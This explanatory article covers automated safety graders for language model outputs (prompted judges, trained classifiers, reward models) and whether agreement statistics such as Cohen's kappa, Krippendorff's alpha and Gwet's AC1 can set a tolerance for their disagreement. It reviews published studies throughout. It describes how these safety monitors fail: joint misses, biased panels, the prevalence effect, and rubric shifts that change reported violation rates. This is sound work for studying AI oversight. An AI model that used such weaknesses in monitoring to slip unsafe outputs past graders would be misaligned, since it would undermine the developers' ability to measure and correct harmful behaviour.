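# Rater Disagreement in Automated Safety Graders: Can Agreement Statistics Set a Tolerance?

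## What is a safety grader, and what would it mean to tolerate disagreement?

A safety grader is a model that labels or scores another model's outputs for safety. Developers use safety graders to count how often a new language model gives harmful answers, to pick out logged conversations for human review, and to train later models to behave more safely. People can do the same work, but a developer may have millions of outputs to check. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a testing tool from the research institute RAND, reports that an automated grader following a simple rubric is orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than non-expert human graders.

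Graders disagree with one another and with people. Some disagreement is unavoidable because people also differ over what is unsafe, so anyone who relies on graders needs a tolerance. This is a limit on disagreement or error, fixed in advance, beyond which they reject the grader or withhold a decision. Statisticians have long summarized disagreement between raters in a single number, an agreement coefficient such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, and the tolerance could be set on that number. Whether that makes sense depends on how graders produce their verdicts and what the tolerance is for.

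### From an output to a verdict

A grader applies a rubric, which defines what counts as unsafe, to an output, usually read together with the request that led to it. *The Safety Operator* (2026), a study of safety instructions in language models, used a rubric with only two categories: "Blocked" for a refusal, a safety warning or a turn to ethics, and "Allowed" for a response that provides the requested information, even with disclaimers. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked the grader six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether the model refused, whether the response was safe and whether it carried warnings. *ResidencyRL* (2026) rates simulated clinical work on a scale from 1 (likely to cause avoidable harm) to 5 (no identifiable risk of avoidable harm). A needless referral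 to the emergency department still earns a 4 or 5, because the rubric separates poor care from unsafe care. Two graders with different rubrics can therefore disagree without either making a mistake.

Graders come in three kinds. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the rubric in its prompt and writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. OpenAI used graders based on language models to check GPT-5's answers against its policies. Developers can change the policy just by editing the prompt, but the edit may shift verdicts in ways they didn't intend. Dev and colleagues treat the judge as a configuration of model, rubric and prompt template, and on that view changing any of them produces a new grader that needs a new test.

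Developers make a trained classifier by fine-tuning a model on labelled examples until it gives the right scores without reading a rubric. The model's weights then encode the policy. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that reads a request, with or without the response, and returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. By default, it flags an item when any score reaches 0.5. A team can change this flagging threshold, which sets how harmful an output must look before the grader flags it. Prompted judges leave less room to adjust the threshold, because the scores that Ovalle and colleagues derived from reasoning models bunched near 0 and 1. A jury of prompted judges also labelled 60,361 of the classifier's training records, so the two kinds of grader are not entirely separate.

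A reward model gives an output a single score, which developers then use to train other models or to choose among their outputs. Its training data consist of preferences: pairs of answers to the same request, with a mark on the better one. In the usual form, the model learns a score *r* such that the probability of answer *a* being preferred to answer *b* is

σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Adding five to every score would change nothing, so no particular score marks the point at which an answer becomes unsafe, and anyone who wants a verdict has to find a cut-off using labelled outputs. Errors also travel further than with the other kinds, since a model trained on the scores learns from the mistakes in them, and reward models that share training data may teach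 the same ones.

### The table of verdicts

For any kind of grader, measuring disagreement starts with a table that has one row for each output and one column for each rater, human or model.

| Output | Grader A | Grader B | Reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flag | flag | unsafe |
| 2 | flag | pass | unsafe |
| 3 | pass | pass | unsafe |
| 4 | pass | flag | safe |
| 5 | flag | flag | safe |
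| 6 | pass | pass | safe |

The reference label is the one that evaluators treat as correct when they check a grader. It usually comes from human experts or a human majority. Output 3 is a joint miss, an unsafe output that every grader passes. Without the reference labels in the last column, it looks the same as output 6, where both graders are right, and output 1 looks the same as output 5. Reference labels cost money and contain errors of their own. *GLiGuard* (2026) reviewed its own safety classifier's apparent mistakes by hand and found that a substantial share came from ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels.

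Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe. Graders A and B each catch 80 of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 safe ones.

| | Unsafe outputs | Safe outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Grader passes | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of outputs that are unsafe, is 10%. The miss rate is the share of unsafe outputs that a grader passes, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false-flag rate is the share of safe outputs that it flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety classifiers, explains that misses expose users to unsafe content, while false flags block safe content and make a product worse to use.

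Published figures do not always use these denominators. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared an automated judge with safety experts on 270 responses. It reported a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, and commented that the judge was rarely too strict. Both rates are shares of all 270 responses, equal to 26 misses and 10 false flags. The paper also reports that 94.4% of the judge's "unsafe" labels were correct, which implies that the experts found roughly 195 responses unsafe and 75 safe. The judge therefore missed about 13% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones, so it was as prone to being too strict as too lenient.

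That sample had a base rate of around 72%, but the base rate in ordinary traffic is much lower. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate the company's harassment policy, which leaves about one violation in 2,150. In the example of 1,000 outputs, 80 of grader A's 170 flags are correct, a little under half. If A kept the same error rates on a million outputs with OpenAI's base rate, it would catch about 373 violations and wrongly flag nearly 100,000 safe outputs, so only about one flag in 270 would be correct.

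### Consistent, or correct?

Psychologists who build tests distinguish reliability, whether ratings are consistent, from validity, whether they measure what they are meant to measure. A grader that passes everything is perfectly reliable but would miss all 100 unsafe outputs in the example. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had language models choose the better of two answers. One model, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself on repeated runs. Yet when the researchers showed each pair in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with about 50% for an unbiased judge. The task was general answer quality, not safety, but a safety grader can be consistent and wrong in the same way.

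Adding graders does not solve this problem, because a whole panel can lean in the same direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges credited models with an appropriate response more often than the stricter clinician did, by 14 to 32 percentage points. The comparison covers only 50 items and one clinician's standard, so the size of the gap may not hold in other settings.

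Reliability still matters. If a grader passes an output on Monday and flags it on Tuesday, at least one of those verdicts is wrong.

### Which disagreement?

"Disagreement" can refer to three different comparisons, and each draws on different columns of the table.

The easiest disagreement to measure is between a grader and itself, which researchers check by running it again on the same outputs and looking for changed verdicts. *The Safety Operator* graded each response five times at temperature 0, the setting at which a model picks its most likely next word, and the verdicts differed on 0.38% of harmful prompts and 0.04% of harmless ones. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, also found that a judge's results varied between runs at temperature 0, even with a fixed random seed. Repetition reveals only noise, because a systematic mistake recurs on every run. A more demanding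 check changes the wording of a response but keeps its meaning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues did this by translating and paraphrasing responses, and a good grader should give the same verdict on every version. Dev and colleagues add the opposite check, rewriting a response so that it clearly breaks the rubric, which should change the verdict.

Comparing graders shows how much a result depends on which one did the grading. *MÖVE* points out that when judges agree poorly, a benchmark score depends on an arbitrary choice of judge. Good agreement is harder to interpret. Graders A and B have identical error rates, but they may get different outputs wrong. If both miss the same 20 unsafe outputs and flag the same 90 safe ones, they never disagree. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 220 outputs, of which 40 are unsafe and 180 are safe. Each grader's accuracy is the same in both cases.

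Only a comparison with human labels directly tests whether a grader is right, and the choice of humans matters. The jury behind Iris Content Guard matched the majority of three annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, matched practitioners' questions to the statistics that answer them. Measuring how often a judge is right and in which direction it errs required correct labels, which no consistency statistic could replace.

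### What is the tolerance for?

A tolerance can be used to decide whether to accept a grader at all. Ovalle and colleagues compared graders with the false-flag rate capped at 5%. Their classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that had nearly matched it at default settings, caught 46.6%. A cap on total errors would be easier to state but would not distinguish misses from false flags. Dev and colleagues tested judges on 32 edited transcripts of AI agents at work, half altered to break the rules and half to comply with them. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got 26 right, but Claude missed five of the 16 violations and wrongly flagged one compliant transcript, while Gemini missed two and wrongly flagged four. Which judge is acceptable depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false flag. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark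 from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives priority to avoiding misses, on the grounds that well-trained models seldom produce violations and the evaluator has to catch those few.

A tolerance can also apply to a single case, sending an output to a person when the graders' verdicts are too far apart or too uncertain. The simplest rule for A and B would send every output on which they disagree. It might send 220 outputs or none, depending on how their errors overlap, but it would never send a joint miss. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) instead has code graders check every run and a person review each flagged run, with the power to overrule the code. This review can correct false flags, but it doesn't catch violations that the code fails to flag.

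The remaining use is to evaluate a whole model, either to report how often it violates a policy or to decide whether to release it. *AILuminate* condenses its results into one grade for people asking "Should I release this system?" For this use, the error that matters is the error in the overall result. Graders A and B would each report a violation rate of 17% for a model whose true rate is 10%, and the figure would look sound because they agree. With the same false-flag rate, a model that never violated the policy would still appear to violate it in 10% of its outputs.

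Rubrics can also change the total. In the Eon benchmark, one ruling on a disputed kind of case reclassified 33 runs as violations and raised the reported rate for Claude Opus 5.5 from 17% to 22%, although the model's behaviour was the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against comparing scores across system cards for a similar reason, since policies, graders and datasets change between them.

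A biased grader may still be good enough for comparing models. If a second model had a true violation rate of 5%, grader A would report 13.5% for it against 17% for the first, so both figures would be wrong but the order would be right. This holds only if the grader errs at similar rates on each model's outputs. If one model's harmless answers look more suspicious than another's, the grader's bias will affect the ranking too. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found that language-model judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe. Three of the eight systems they tested also appeared to give fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get round a model's safeguards) than to the same requests unaltered. The researchers list the evaluator's behaviour as one possible cause.

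## How do agreement coefficients work?

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose graders A and B from the previous section make independent errors, so a miss by A on an unsafe output doesn't change the chance that B misses it too, and the same goes for false flags on safe outputs. Both graders then catch 64 of the 100 unsafe outputs, each catches another 16 that the other misses, and both miss 4. Both wrongly flag 9 of the 900 safe outputs, each flags another 81 that the other passes, and both pass 729. Adding the counts for unsafe and safe outputs gives a table that needs no reference labels.

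| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 73 | 97 | 170 |
| A passes | 97 | 733 | 830 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The graders agree on 806 outputs, or 80.6%. If each had instead flagged 17% of outputs at random, without reading them, they would still agree 71.8% of the time, because both would flag 2.9% (0.17 × 0.17) and both would pass 68.9% (0.83 × 0.83). Norman and colleagues object to exact-match agreement, the usual way of validating language-model judges, because it makes no allowance for chance and overstates how well a judge tells good answers from bad.

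The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For A and B this is (0.806 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718) = 0.31. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

In Cohen's formula, chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater kept its own flag rate but assigned flags without regard to the output. A and B make independent errors, but their verdicts are correlated because both graders respond to the same harm, and this raises kappa above zero.

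The number of categories also affects kappa. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from statistician Kilem Gwet's handbook, compares two methods of diagnosing 223 psychiatric patients. The methods agreed on only 58.7% of patients, but there were four possible diagnoses, so chance agreement was about 27% and kappa was 0.43. That is higher than the kappa for A and B, who agreed far more often.

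### Ordered ratings, larger groups and numerical scores

Cohen's kappa suits two raters and unordered categories. Other kinds of rating require other coefficients, most of which also define chance agreement differently.

| Coefficient | Ratings it suits | Raters | What it takes chance to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories | Two | Each rater keeps its own rates and ignores the output |
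| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories | Two | The same, with larger penalties for wider gaps |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered categories | Two or more | All raters share one pooled set of rates |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any type, including incomplete data | Two or more | Two ratings drawn at random from the pool of all ratings |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Two or more | No chance term; zero means that scores carry no information about the output |

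Weighted kappa is useful for ordered ratings such as *ResidencyRL*'s five-point safety scale. Plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa assigns a penalty *w* to each pair of ratings and compares the penalties the raters incurred with those that chance would produce:

weighted κ = 1 − Σ *w*·(observed share) / Σ *w*·(chance share)

With linear weights, the penalty for a disagreement is the distance between the two ratings, so the penalty for a 1 against a 5 is four times that for a 4 against a 5. With quadratic weights, it is sixteen times as large. The choice of weights affects the coefficient. Warrens (2013) showed that the seven versions of weighted kappa for a three-point scale measure the same thing "to a different extent", so a value from one cannot be compared with a value from another. Weighted kappa also needs a minimum number of cases, which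 Cicchetti and Fleiss used simulations to put between 20 and 100, depending on the number of points on the scale (*Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*).

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters by counting the pairs that agree. If four of five graders flag an output and one passes it, 6 of the 10 pairs agree. Averaging that share over all outputs gives the observed agreement. To estimate chance agreement, Fleiss pooled all the ratings, found the share *p* in each category, and added the squares *p*². With two raters, Fleiss' kappa is the same as an older coefficient, Scott's pi. For A and B, Scott's pi also equals Cohen's kappa because both flag at the same rate.

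Klaus Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The user supplies a distance between ratings. It can be 0 or 1 for plain categories, a squared difference for scores, or a measure of overlap for sets of labels. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, recommends alpha for messy data because, of the kappa-type coefficients it compares, only alpha still works when some ratings are missing. When every rater has given a yes-or-no verdict on every output, alpha adds little. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, derive the exact relationship:

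α = κ<sub>F</sub> + (1 − κ<sub>F</sub>) / *NR*

where κ<sub>F</sub> is Fleiss' kappa, *N* the number of outputs and *R* the number of raters. On the six-output table in the previous section, kappa is 0.33 and alpha 0.39. On the 1,000 outputs the two differ by less than 0.001, so a paper that reports both has reported one result twice.

For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation splits the variance of the scores into parts. Some of it comes from real differences between outputs, some from raters who score higher or lower across the board, and the rest is noise. The coefficient is the share that comes from the outputs:

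ICC = σ²<sub>output</sub> / (σ²<sub>output</sub> + σ²<sub>rater</sub> + σ²<sub>noise</sub>)

This is the absolute-agreement version. A consistency version leaves out the rater term. If one grader scores four outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, consistency is a perfect 1, but absolute agreement is 0.77. Reward model scores have no fixed zero, so absolute agreement between two reward models would partly measure an arbitrary offset.

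An intraclass correlation can also describe the average of several raters, which is steadier than any one rater's score. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of how to compare judges' scores across different requests, reports an alpha of 0.571 for a single human annotator's grade and an intraclass correlation of 0.802 for the panel's mean grade. A standard formula for averaging, *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), gives about 0.80 for *k* = 3 raters with an individual reliability ρ of 0.571, assuming that their errors are independent. Quoting the panel's figure for a single rater would greatly overstate that rater's reliability.

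Choices about which verdicts to count and how to group them also change the coefficient. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, a judge and a human rate 100 items, and both may answer "cannot assess". Dropping every item on which either abstained gives a kappa of 0.42, counting abstentions as "no" gives 0.39, and keeping them as a third category gives 0.37. Pooling different criteria can have a larger effect. In another of their examples, a common criterion has a kappa of 0.9 and a rare one has 0.2. The average is 0.55, but a kappa computed on all the verdicts together is about 0.85 because most of them come from the common criterion. Pooling could likewise hide poor agreement on a rare category of harm when a safety grader scores many categories separately.

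### Why kappa falls when violations are rare

Two better graders, C and D, each miss 20% of unsafe outputs, as A and B do, but wrongly flag only 2% of safe ones. Their errors are again independent. The table shows how often C and D agree as the base rate falls.

| Base rate | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.0% | 51.6% | 0.63 |
| 10% | 93.3% | 82.3% | 0.62 |
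| 1% | 95.8% | 94.6% | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | 96.1% | 95.9% | 0.03 |

The graders are the same in every row, but agreement rises from 82% to 96% while kappa drops almost to zero. Statisticians call this the prevalence effect. Even the lowest base rate in the table is about twice the harassment violation rate that OpenAI estimated for GPT-5.4.

The counts behind the last row, for 100,000 outputs of which 100 are unsafe, explain the result.

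| | D flags | D passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C flags | 104 | 1,974 | 2,078 |
| C passes | 1,974 | 95,948 | 97,922 |
| Total | 2,078 | 97,922 | 100,000 |

Almost all the agreement consists of outputs that both graders pass. D also flags only 104 of the 2,078 outputs that C flags, or 5%, and random flagging at the same rates would have produced about 43 joint flags. C and D flag so few outputs that their agreement would be 95.8% even if they never flagged the same one.

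For two graders with the same error rates and independent errors, the effect has a compact formula:

κ = *J*² × *b*(1 − *b*) / *f*(1 − *f*)

Here *b* is the base rate, *f* is the share of outputs each grader flags, and *J* is 1 minus the miss rate minus the false-flag rate. As violations become rarer, *b* goes to zero but *f* does not, because the graders still flag 2% of safe outputs, so kappa goes to zero too. If C and D made no false flags, *f* would shrink along with *b* and kappa would approach 0.8. Rare violations lower kappa this much only because false flags come to outnumber correct ones. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, a judge that catches five of ten positives among 100 items, with no false alarms, still has a kappa of 0.64.

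Kappa also becomes unstable. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, C and D would each flag about 21, with about one in common. Kappa would be −0.02 if they shared none and 0.12 if they shared three.

In the extreme case, one rater gives every item the same rating, so chance agreement equals observed agreement and kappa is zero however often the raters agree. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 both for an attribute on which raters agreed about 13 of 14 models and for one on which they agreed about all 14. If every rating for the second attribute was identical, the formula divides zero by zero. In that case, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting the counts and marking the coefficient as not available.

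### A flaw in kappa or a correct warning?

Researchers have disputed how to interpret this for several decades. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, described two paradoxes in the medical literature. One is the prevalence effect. The other concerns raters who use the categories at different rates. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* explains that two pairs of raters can agree equally often, yet the pair with more similar rates can have the lower kappa.

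Suppose two graders agree on 800 of 1,000 outputs and both flag 50 of them. If each flags 150 outputs in total, kappa is 0.22. If one flags 250 and the other only 50, kappa is 0.27, though their standards are clearly further apart. The higher value is partly justified, because the stricter grader flags everything the more lenient one flags. But kappa is misleading as a measure of whether graders apply the same standard. Scott's pi, which pools the two flag rates, is 0.22 in both cases.

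Gwet took the paradoxes as evidence that Cohen had defined chance agreement badly. *Kappa Statistic is not Satisfactory for Assessing the Extent of Agreement* (Gwet, 2002) set out kappa's limitations, and *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) offered a replacement called AC1. His main objection, given in his handbook chapter, is that multiplying the raters' flag rates yields a probability of agreement only if their ratings are independent, and in a real study they aren't. Two graders that both pass a soup recipe aren't choosing at random, so there is no reason to attribute their agreement to luck.

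Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters agree by chance only on hard items. Raters are taken to be certain about the other items and to toss a fair coin for the hard ones. When at least one rater tosses a coin, the two agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of items that involve a coin toss. Because nobody can observe that share, Gwet estimated it from how evenly the ratings divide, as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average flag rate. Chance agreement is then 2π(1 − π), and the rest of the formula is the same as kappa's. For C and D at a base rate of 0.1%, AC1 is 0.96. For A and B it is 0.73, compared with a kappa of 0.31.

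Supporters of AC1 point to its stability. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet coauthored, applied both coefficients to diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients and found AC1 steadier and less affected by prevalence.

In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) replied that AC1 gets its high values because its allowance for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is the probability that two independent raters with the same flag rate π would *disagree*. This allowance shrinks as ratings become more lopsided, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. In one example, two raters each rate 90% of cases positive and disagree as much as those rates permit, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76. Vach and Gerke also reject the claim that AC1 is less biased, because Gwet measured bias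 against a "true" value defined within AC1's own framework.

Their objection is reasonable for safety graders. Two graders that flag a random 2% of outputs, without reading any, would have a kappa of zero and an AC1 of 0.96. C and D, which each catch 80% of violations, have the same AC1 to two decimal places. AC1's estimate of how often raters guess is also hard to believe. It implies that C and D decide by coin toss on about 97% of outputs when the base rate is 50%, but on about 8% when it is 0.1%, although they work in the same way at both base rates.

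A low kappa can result from careless graders or from very rare violations, and the value alone can't show which. Graders C and D are better than A and B, yet they have a kappa of 0.03 at a base rate of 0.1%, while A and B have 0.31 at 10%. The low value does mean that, on this traffic, one grader seldom confirms the other's flag, and anyone who acts on flags needs to know that.

Recent AI papers often favour AC1 over kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because the paper's human-labelled test sets are deliberately skewed. It reports raw agreement, AC1 and a coefficient called PABAK, which fixes chance agreement at 50% for two categories. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that tracks AI harms through social media, found kappas of 0.000 where one annotator had always chosen the same answer. It attributes them to the prevalence effect and cites AC1 as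 evidence of strong reliability. But an annotator who always chooses the same answer has given no evidence of being able to tell the two kinds of item apart, and neither a kappa of zero nor a high AC1 shows whether they can.

The choice of coefficient can change the conclusion considerably. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* reports that a rater agreed with a senior colleague on 91.2% of decisions, which gave a kappa of 0.630 but an AC1 of 0.885. For this reason, Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, recommend that researchers choose their main coefficient before they see the results and report at least one alternative, along with the raw agreement and how common each label is. They don't think any formula can settle whether agreement on absence should count. An engineer who leaves most boxes on an aircraft checklist unticked may still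 have inspected every item, in which case the blanks are informative. But annotators who disagree about whether an ambiguous drawing shows a rabbit or a duck will agree that it contains no giraffe, and adding more absent animals to the list would raise their agreement without making it more useful.

A simpler remedy is to report agreement on flags and agreement on passes separately. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* argues for this in medicine, where a doctor who has made a diagnosis wants to know how likely a colleague is to confirm it. For C and D in the last table, agreement is 5% on flags and 98% on passes. In their study of safety judges, Vishnubhotla and colleagues go partway by reporting raw agreement next to alpha and kappa, because safety labels are so often lopsided. But raw agreement still combines flags and passes, so it mostly reflects agreement on passes.

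### Comparing a grader with reference labels

Researchers also use kappa to compare a grader with reference labels. Grader A is correct on 890 of the 1,000 outputs, and its kappa against the reference is 0.53. Kappa stays the same if A's verdicts are treated as the reference and the original reference labels as the grader. But this new grader misses 90 of 170 unsafe outputs, or 53%, while A missed 20%. Kappa therefore cannot distinguish a grader that misses violations from one that flags too much. Rao and Callison-Burch ask researchers to publish the full two-by-two table, or at least enough to recover the errors in each direction.

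They also warn against reporting redundant coefficients. For yes-or-no verdicts, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation are all equal, so reporting several adds no evidence. Kappa differs from them only when the grader and the reference flag at different rates. For grader A, the correlation is 0.56, slightly above kappa, because A flags 17% of outputs and only 10% are unsafe.

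In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the right answers are known. They prefer Youden's *J*, the quantity in the formula above, because it does not depend on the base rate and directly measures how much a grader shrinks real differences between models. Grader A's *J* is 0.7, so in the previous section it reduced a five-point difference in violation rates to 3.5 points.

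In one of their cases, 83 of 1,000 responses were violations. One judge missed 20 violations and wrongly flagged 133 safe responses, while another missed 36 and wrongly flagged 69. Kappa, calculated from these counts, is higher for the second judge (0.42 against 0.38), but *J* is higher for the first (0.61 against 0.49). Most people whose main concern is missed violations would also prefer the first judge. *J* also has a weakness, because it gives the miss rate and the false-flag rate equal weight at any base rate. For grader C, it stays at 0.78 even when violations make up 0.1% of traffic and 96% of the grader's flags are wrong.

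## How much do safety graders disagree in practice?

Agreement among safety graders varies too much for a single figure to describe it. When six language-model judges answered the same questions about the same responses, their Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.04, slightly worse than chance, to 0.93 across questions, topics and languages. Other studies find similar swings when the wording of a response changes, or when a judge grades outputs unlike those its developers tested it on.

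### The question matters

That range comes from Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who took two kinds of request from a safety benchmark. The first kind asks for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for a decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan. The second concerns violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics. Varying names and places brought the totals to 300 and 56 requests, respectively. GPT-4o-mini answered them, and six judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Command A, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o-mini itself) then answered six yes-or-no questions about each response. The table gives alpha for the English responses, with raw agreement in brackets.

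| Question about the response | Regulated advice | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Is the response helpful? | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

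The judges agreed most on refusals, which are visible in the text, and least on questions that require interpretation. The alpha of 0.40 for refusals of regulated advice is low mostly because of the prevalence effect, since almost none of those responses were refusals. The alpha of −0.04 for safety is not mostly due to this effect, because raw agreement was also low.

One judge accounts for most of that disagreement. Across the six languages in the study, Claude Haiku agreed with the other judges on only 45% of the regulated-advice responses. The published averages imply that the other five agreed with one another on about 93%, but their average kappa was only about 0.07 because they called the great majority of responses safe. Without Haiku, the panel would look nearly unanimous, but there would be little evidence that its members can recognise unsafe advice.

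Haiku may also have been right. Its stated reason was that a language model should not give such advice, and the judges' instructions list "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences" as an example of unsafe content. On a literal reading, the five judges in the majority did not follow the rubric. The instructions are also confusing because they ask whether a response contains anything unsafe but define "yes" to mean that it is safe. The researchers collected no human labels, so the study can't show which judges were correct, and the rubric may have caused some of the disagreement.

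Haiku was less strict when the researchers asked about the requests alone. It rated 73% of the English regulated-advice requests safe, close to the figures for most other judges. Gemma was the outlier, rating only 13% safe and putting most of the rest in a middle category for requests that could serve good or bad ends.

Judges agreed more on violent topics because GPT-4o-mini mostly refused those requests or gave standard disclaimers, and a refusal is easy to recognise as safe. The alpha of 0.60 is therefore weak evidence of how well judges would agree on responses that did contain violent material. The study had few such responses because GPT-4o-mini was the only model writing them.

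Studies with other judges also find that agreement depends on which graders are compared. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) used a trained classifier, Llama Guard 3, and two large prompted judges. In the one test scenario where agreement fell below the study's threshold of 0.6, the two prompted judges had a kappa of 0.80 with each other but only 0.24 and 0.28 with the classifier. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer from retrieved documents, reports kappas of 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66 among three automated judges. Each judge was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm, and Llama Guard flagged fewer responses than the others. Such a difference in flagging threshold can lower kappa even when two graders would rank the outputs in the same order.

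### Comparing judges with people

Clear criteria also help automated judges agree with human raters. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) studied replies to users who show signs of psychosis, using seven yes-or-no criteria that psychologists and psychiatrists helped write. Four models replied to 16 messages adapted from clinical case descriptions, and two people rated all 64 replies on every criterion. The two raters had a kappa of 0.80, and they discussed their disagreements to produce consensus labels.

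Kappa with the consensus was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a Qwen model and 0.56 for Kimi K2. Gemini matched the consensus perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, which can be checked directly in the text. The majority vote of the three judges had a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the user's delusion, which is a matter of degree. The figures for single criteria are imprecise because they rest on 64 replies. The two human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training.

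Automated judges can also do worse on a criterion that people find clear. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people labelled 185 responses to harmful requests and agreed almost perfectly on which were refusals (kappa 0.95) and which complied unsafely (0.96). Two automated judges matched the final human labels about as well on refusals, with kappas of 0.92 and 0.95, but reached only 0.78 and 0.76 on unsafe compliance. One judge wrongly flagged six responses as unsafe compliance and the other seven, while each missed only one, so both applied the criterion more strictly than the people did. The confidence intervals are wide, and a larger sample might show a smaller gap.

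Agreement among automated judges doesn't show that they agree with people. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) ran one judge with three prompts, and the average kappa between the versions was 0.75. The final automated labels matched a human rater's on 72 of 105 responses, for a kappa of 0.56. Because there was only one human rater, some of the gap may reflect that person's own views.

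Kappa depends heavily on the sample, as a study with the opposite result shows. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude to identify unsafe compliance. Claude's kappa was 0.86 with a human annotator but only 0.67 with GPT-4o, even though the two models gave the same verdict 95.2% of the time. The human comparison deliberately included extra unsafe responses, while in the GPT-4o comparison each model flagged only about 21 of 250 responses. The lower base rate alone would reduce kappa, so the figures don't show that Claude agreed better with the person than with GPT-4o.

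Graders' agreement with people also varies by topic. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 automated judges which of two responses was safer, using 2,303 pairs. Overall, the judges matched the human verdict on 62% to 71% of pairs. The range was 66% to 78% for child sexual abuse material and 47% to 59% for self-harm, although only 108 pairs concerned self-harm. Some of the disagreement came from the study's design. When two responses were equally safe, the human annotators were encouraged to choose the better-written one, while the judges were told to declare a tie. Only the annotators had a detailed rubric.

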